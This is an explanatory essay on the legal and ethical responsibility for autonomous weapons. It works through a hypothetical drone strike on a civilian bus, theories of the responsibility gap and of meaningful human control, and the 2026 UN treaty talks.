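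How much an officer can decide before launch depends largely on the target. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage at the time. A military radar qualifies by its nature, so an officer can judge in the morning that any radar of a certain type will still be a lawful target in the afternoon. A bus qualifies only through its use, so it may be a lawful target while it takes soldiers to the front and a civilian object again once they get off.

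Proportionality is harder to judge in advance. An officer can find out how many people live near a road, but not who will be standing beside the target. The military advantage can change too. The ICRC accepts that an army attacking radars to break an air-defence system may weigh each strike as part of the whole attack, so destroying one of the twelve radars around the airfield could count for more than it would on its own. But if the general cancelled the landing while the drones were in the air, much of that advantage would disappear, and any drones that had lost contact would attack anyway.

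Precautions are the hardest requirement to complete before launch, because the duty to call off an unlawful attack continues until the strike. The ICRC doesn't think a timer or other technical feature satisfies this duty by itself. It also argues that a commander can't skip a precaution just because an autonomous weapon makes it impossible. If a piloted drone could do the same job and leave time to abort, the law may require the commander to use the drone instead.

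Weapons that select people as targets must also be able to recognize when a soldier is surrendering or badly wounded, and so no longer a lawful target. Even states disagree about what a white flag means. The United States and Canada take it as a wish to negotiate, while France and Belgium take it as surrender. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It campaigns for a treaty on these weapons and concedes that governments disagree about which limits the existing rules already impose.

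### One strike on a bus

Suppose the enemy is sending reinforcements to an airfield by road. At 10:00 a colonel has an operator launch a drone to find and destroy a troop carrier on a 40-kilometre stretch of the road. The drone loses contact at 10:40. At 11:30 it hits a green bus and kills 19 people who were fleeing a nearby town. The ICRC has raised a similar possibility, that civilian buses shaped like troop transports could trigger an autonomous weapon.

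| | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The search area, the target type and the loss of contact | Questioned the order before launch, but nothing after 10:40 |
| Colonel | The software mistook 3% of buses for troop carriers in tests; two days earlier, the road had no civilian traffic | Asked for newer information, set a shorter time limit or used a piloted drone |
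| Developer | The software mistook 5 of 10 green buses, but only 1 of 190 others | Reported the two results separately, or fixed the fault |
| State | Weapon reviewers saw only the 3% average; a liaison officer at headquarters heard about the evacuation at 9:30 | Demanded the full results, and passed on the warning before launch |

The operator probably bears the least blame, much like a gunner who fires at coordinates that someone else has checked.

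The colonel's position is worse. The ICRC would consider an attack indiscriminate if the person activating an autonomous weapon did not know what else might trigger it. The colonel knew that buses might, but believed there were none. The colonel should still have called headquarters about the 3 per cent figure, because even a low error rate matters if many buses use the road. If errors were independent, the chance of mistaking at least one bus in an evacuation convoy of 30 would be 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60 per cent. The colonel may therefore have failed to take feasible precautions. A war-crimes conviction is much less likely because the colonel meant to hit soldiers, and the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge.

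The developer knew the most important fact about the software, but its engineers didn't plan the attack, so their liability would depend mainly on national law. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* protects some military contractors whose equipment met government specifications. It does not protect a contractor that knew of a danger the government didn't know about and concealed it.

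The state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not anyone can identify a guilty individual. It also had two chances to prevent the deaths, one of which was its review of the weapon. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to review whether new weapons can be used lawfully, and the ICRC argues that reviewers can't do this properly without understanding how the weapon will behave. Here the reviewers accepted an average that hid a 50 per cent error rate for green buses.

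Small changes in the facts would shift the blame considerably. If the liaison officer had told the colonel about the convoy at 9:30, launching the drone would have been at least reckless. If the evacuation had begun at 10:50, no warning could have reached the drone, and the main issue would be whether the colonel should have expected civilians to flee.

### The responsibility gap

Several people could have prevented the strike on the bus, but in *The responsibility gap* (2004) the philosopher Andreas Matthias considered cases in which no one could. He argued that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it well enough. A machine that learns may acquire rules that its makers never wrote and its operators never see. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that no one is responsible for some of the harm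 they do.

Robert Sparrow, who later co-wrote the article on minotaur teams, applied this idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have signalled their surrender, and argued that no one could fairly be held responsible. The programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, and they can't foresee everything a learning system will do. The commander didn't choose the target. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer. Sparrow believed that a just war requires someone who can fairly answer for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

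His argument is strongest for machines that act on reasons of their own. The drone that hit the bus only matched an object to a profile, and investigators could trace the mistake to a misleading test report and a warning that no one passed on. There would be a true responsibility gap only if everyone had taken reasonable care and the software had failed in a way that no sensible test would have revealed.

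An autonomous weapon could kill people without anyone being responsible, but armies already accept something similar with ordinary weapons. If the fuse in a well-made shell fails and the shell lands on a house, perhaps no one is to blame. Someone who shares Sparrow's concern can reply that the shell didn't select the house, and that software which selects targets may fail like this regularly. But an army that knows its drones will sometimes hit buses for reasons it can't explain has chosen to accept those deaths, which makes it harder to say that no one is responsible.

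### Three ways to assign responsibility

The most direct reply to Sparrow is that a commander is responsible for the decision to deploy. The ICRC insists that a human always decides to launch the weapon. It compares using a weapon whose effects the user can't understand or predict to "blind firing". On this view, unpredictability adds to the commander's responsibility.

This reply establishes responsibility for taking a risk, which is different from responsibility for a killing. Suppose 1,000 colonels each launch one drone with a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, and one drone does. All of them took the same risk, so it seems unfair to punish only the unlucky colonel for the deaths, but excusing that colonel seems disrespectful to the people who died. The same problem arises with dangerous drivers, and the law often punishes them more severely if they kill someone.

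Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable only if they knew or should have known that subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. A drone can't legally commit a crime, but the doctrine would apply if the operator had deliberately added civilian buses to the target list and the colonel had ignored it. It also suggests a sensible standard for repeated errors, since a colonel who knows that one drone has hit a bus has reason to expect that another with the same software could do the same.

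State responsibility fits unapproved attacks best, because victims don't need to prove which officer or engineer was at fault. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without admitting legal liability. The settlement did not establish who should have acted differently. States therefore need to investigate individuals as well as compensate victims, or their armed forces will have little reason to change.

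### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" became popular in the 2010s among campaigners who wanted more than a person pressing a button. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, in which people control an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own.

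Their version has two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

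The drone that hit the bus fails the first condition. The colonel had a reason to spare civilians, but the drone responded to shape and colour and would have hit the bus whoever was inside. It probably fails the second as well. The developer understood the software but not the road, the colonel had old information about the road and didn't know about the green buses, and the liaison officer knew only about the evacuation.

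Approval is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control in this sense. A naval gun defending a ship far from civilian traffic could meet both conditions without anyone approving its shots. An officer with nine seconds to review each target could approve every attack and still not understand what the software was likely to get wrong.

The conditions are hard to turn into a test. Tracking is a matter of degree, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't give a threshold that a weapon reviewer could use to decide whether a drone responds well enough to human reasons. People's reasons may also conflict. A general's wish to win quickly and a lawyer's wish to protect a town could require different behaviour from the same machine.

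### Command instead of control

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that "control" is the wrong aim for increasingly capable machines, because it assumes that machines can do little by themselves and that people will micromanage them. In the Australian doctrine the paper uses, control is authority over part of what subordinates do and focuses on carrying out orders. Command also includes responsibility, accountability, decision-making and leadership.

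They propose basing the relationship on mission command, which involves establishing the intent, assigning roles and responsibilities, setting rules and constraints, and monitoring progress. The colonel would have had to set limits that suited the road and check whether the situation had changed, without steering the drone or approving its choice of target.

Hepworth and colleagues argue well against equating meaningful control with constant supervision. Their argument has less force against Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, whose conditions for such control allow a machine to act alone. It is also unclear how far a machine can take a subordinate's place. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "Yes and No" on whether machines can meet several principles of mission command.

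Their proposal usefully identifies a particular person, since a commander remains responsible after delegating a task. But a commander can be formally accountable for a drone without having learned about its weaknesses, so "meaningful" command would need something like the tracing condition.

### Does machine killing violate human dignity?

Some people would object to autonomous weapons even if they never made a mistake. They believe that being killed by a machine wrongs people, including lawful targets, because no one has considered each person's life and found a reason to take it. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quotes an ICRC expert as saying that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, a summary of the ICRC's ethical position, adds that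 a machine may explain what caused a death but can't justify it.

One reply is that ordinary weapons also kill people whom no one has considered individually. A gunner who shells a wood may not know who is in it. If machines killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, insisting on a human decision would lead to more civilian deaths to preserve a human role that many victims would never have noticed.

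A defender of the objection can answer that the gunner at least decided, for a reason, to shell that wood at that time. Someone who sends out a drone to hunt men carrying rifles leaves the choice of victim to a match between sensor data and a stored profile. This distinguishes the drone from the shell but not from an anti-personnel landmine, which also goes off without anyone choosing the victim. Most states have banned those mines, mainly because they kill civilians indiscriminately, so the ban only partly supports an argument about dignity.

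The objection applies to weapons that select people. It gives little reason to require approval for each strike on a radar or an incoming missile. Even for strikes on people, approval may not answer the objection, because an officer who has nine seconds for each name on a list can hardly consider that person's life.

### When a person signs every order

High role-exchange can spread responsibility thinly even if a human is in the loop for every action. Suppose a general signs each order that a campaign-planning program drafts. To isolate an enemy garrison, the program proposes destroying twelve bridges over three days. A lawyer reviews each order separately and finds the harm to civilians acceptable, because they can use the next bridge. After the twelfth strike, a town of 30,000 people can't bring in food or reach a hospital.

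The ICRC counts indirect harm of this kind in the proportionality judgement if the attacker could reasonably foresee it. But the lawyers looked at single bridges, the intelligence staff supplied the map, and engineers decided how much weight the program would give to civilian hardship. The general signed all twelve orders among several hundred others. Each did part of the work, and no one judged the whole plan. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in 1980. It can arise without AI, but a program that does most of the planning can make it worse.

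The general's signature makes it easy to find someone to hold legally responsible, but the general may not have understood the plan. Although the radar-hunting drones attack without approval, they could meet the tracing condition better if the officer who launched them understood the area and the software's limits.

Proposed rules on autonomous weapons would probably not help the town. The ICRC's definition leaves out software that only supports human decisions, although the ordinary law of armed conflict still applies to the attacks. The army could require a named officer to judge the combined effects before the general signs the first order. It could also record who set the program's priorities, so that investigators would have evidence beyond the signature.

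### The United Nations talks

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC called for a binding agreement by 2026, and 152 states then voted for a General Assembly resolution, according to Ethik und Militär's *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems*.

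The ICRC (2026) favours a "two-tier" approach to autonomous weapons. It would ban those whose effects users can't predict and those that target people. It would regulate the rest by limiting their targets, area, duration and number of strikes, and by requiring effective supervision and a way to intervene, but it doesn't ask for a person to approve every strike.

By August 2026 the convention's group of government experts had a draft text. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed the draft's requirements for human judgement and control, realistic testing and predictable behaviour, and called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. But the draft did not ban weapons that target people, and it no longer included a provision limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. That provision would have allowed drones to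 attack tanks but not buses commandeered by an army.

On 29 October, 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee to advance the talks to negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia preferred voluntary guidelines. China, which has proposed a narrowly defined ban, did not vote against.

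The vote had limited practical effect because the convention works by consensus, which gives any party a veto. Before the November review conference in Geneva, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that the United States and Russia looked set to resist negotiations on binding rules. At the conference, Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, according to JURIST. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. They had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft in 2027, while Peru's ambassador had suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

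The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument, and states will then decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described the agreement as watered down. The convention's last new protocol dates from 2003, so a mandate to draft something by a fixed date is some progress. But the states that blocked a treaty mandate in November can also veto the finished draft.

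Supporters of a treaty have another route. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, points out that a majority of the convention's parties, at least 65, could convene a negotiating conference open to all states. The coalition counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument or open to negotiating one, but some might be unwilling to proceed over American and Russian objections. Most governments did something similar with landmines, agreeing on limited rules under the convention in 1996 and then banning anti-personnel mines in a separate treaty the following year. The ICRC credits that treaty with a vast decrease in mine victims, although the United States, Russia and China never joined it.
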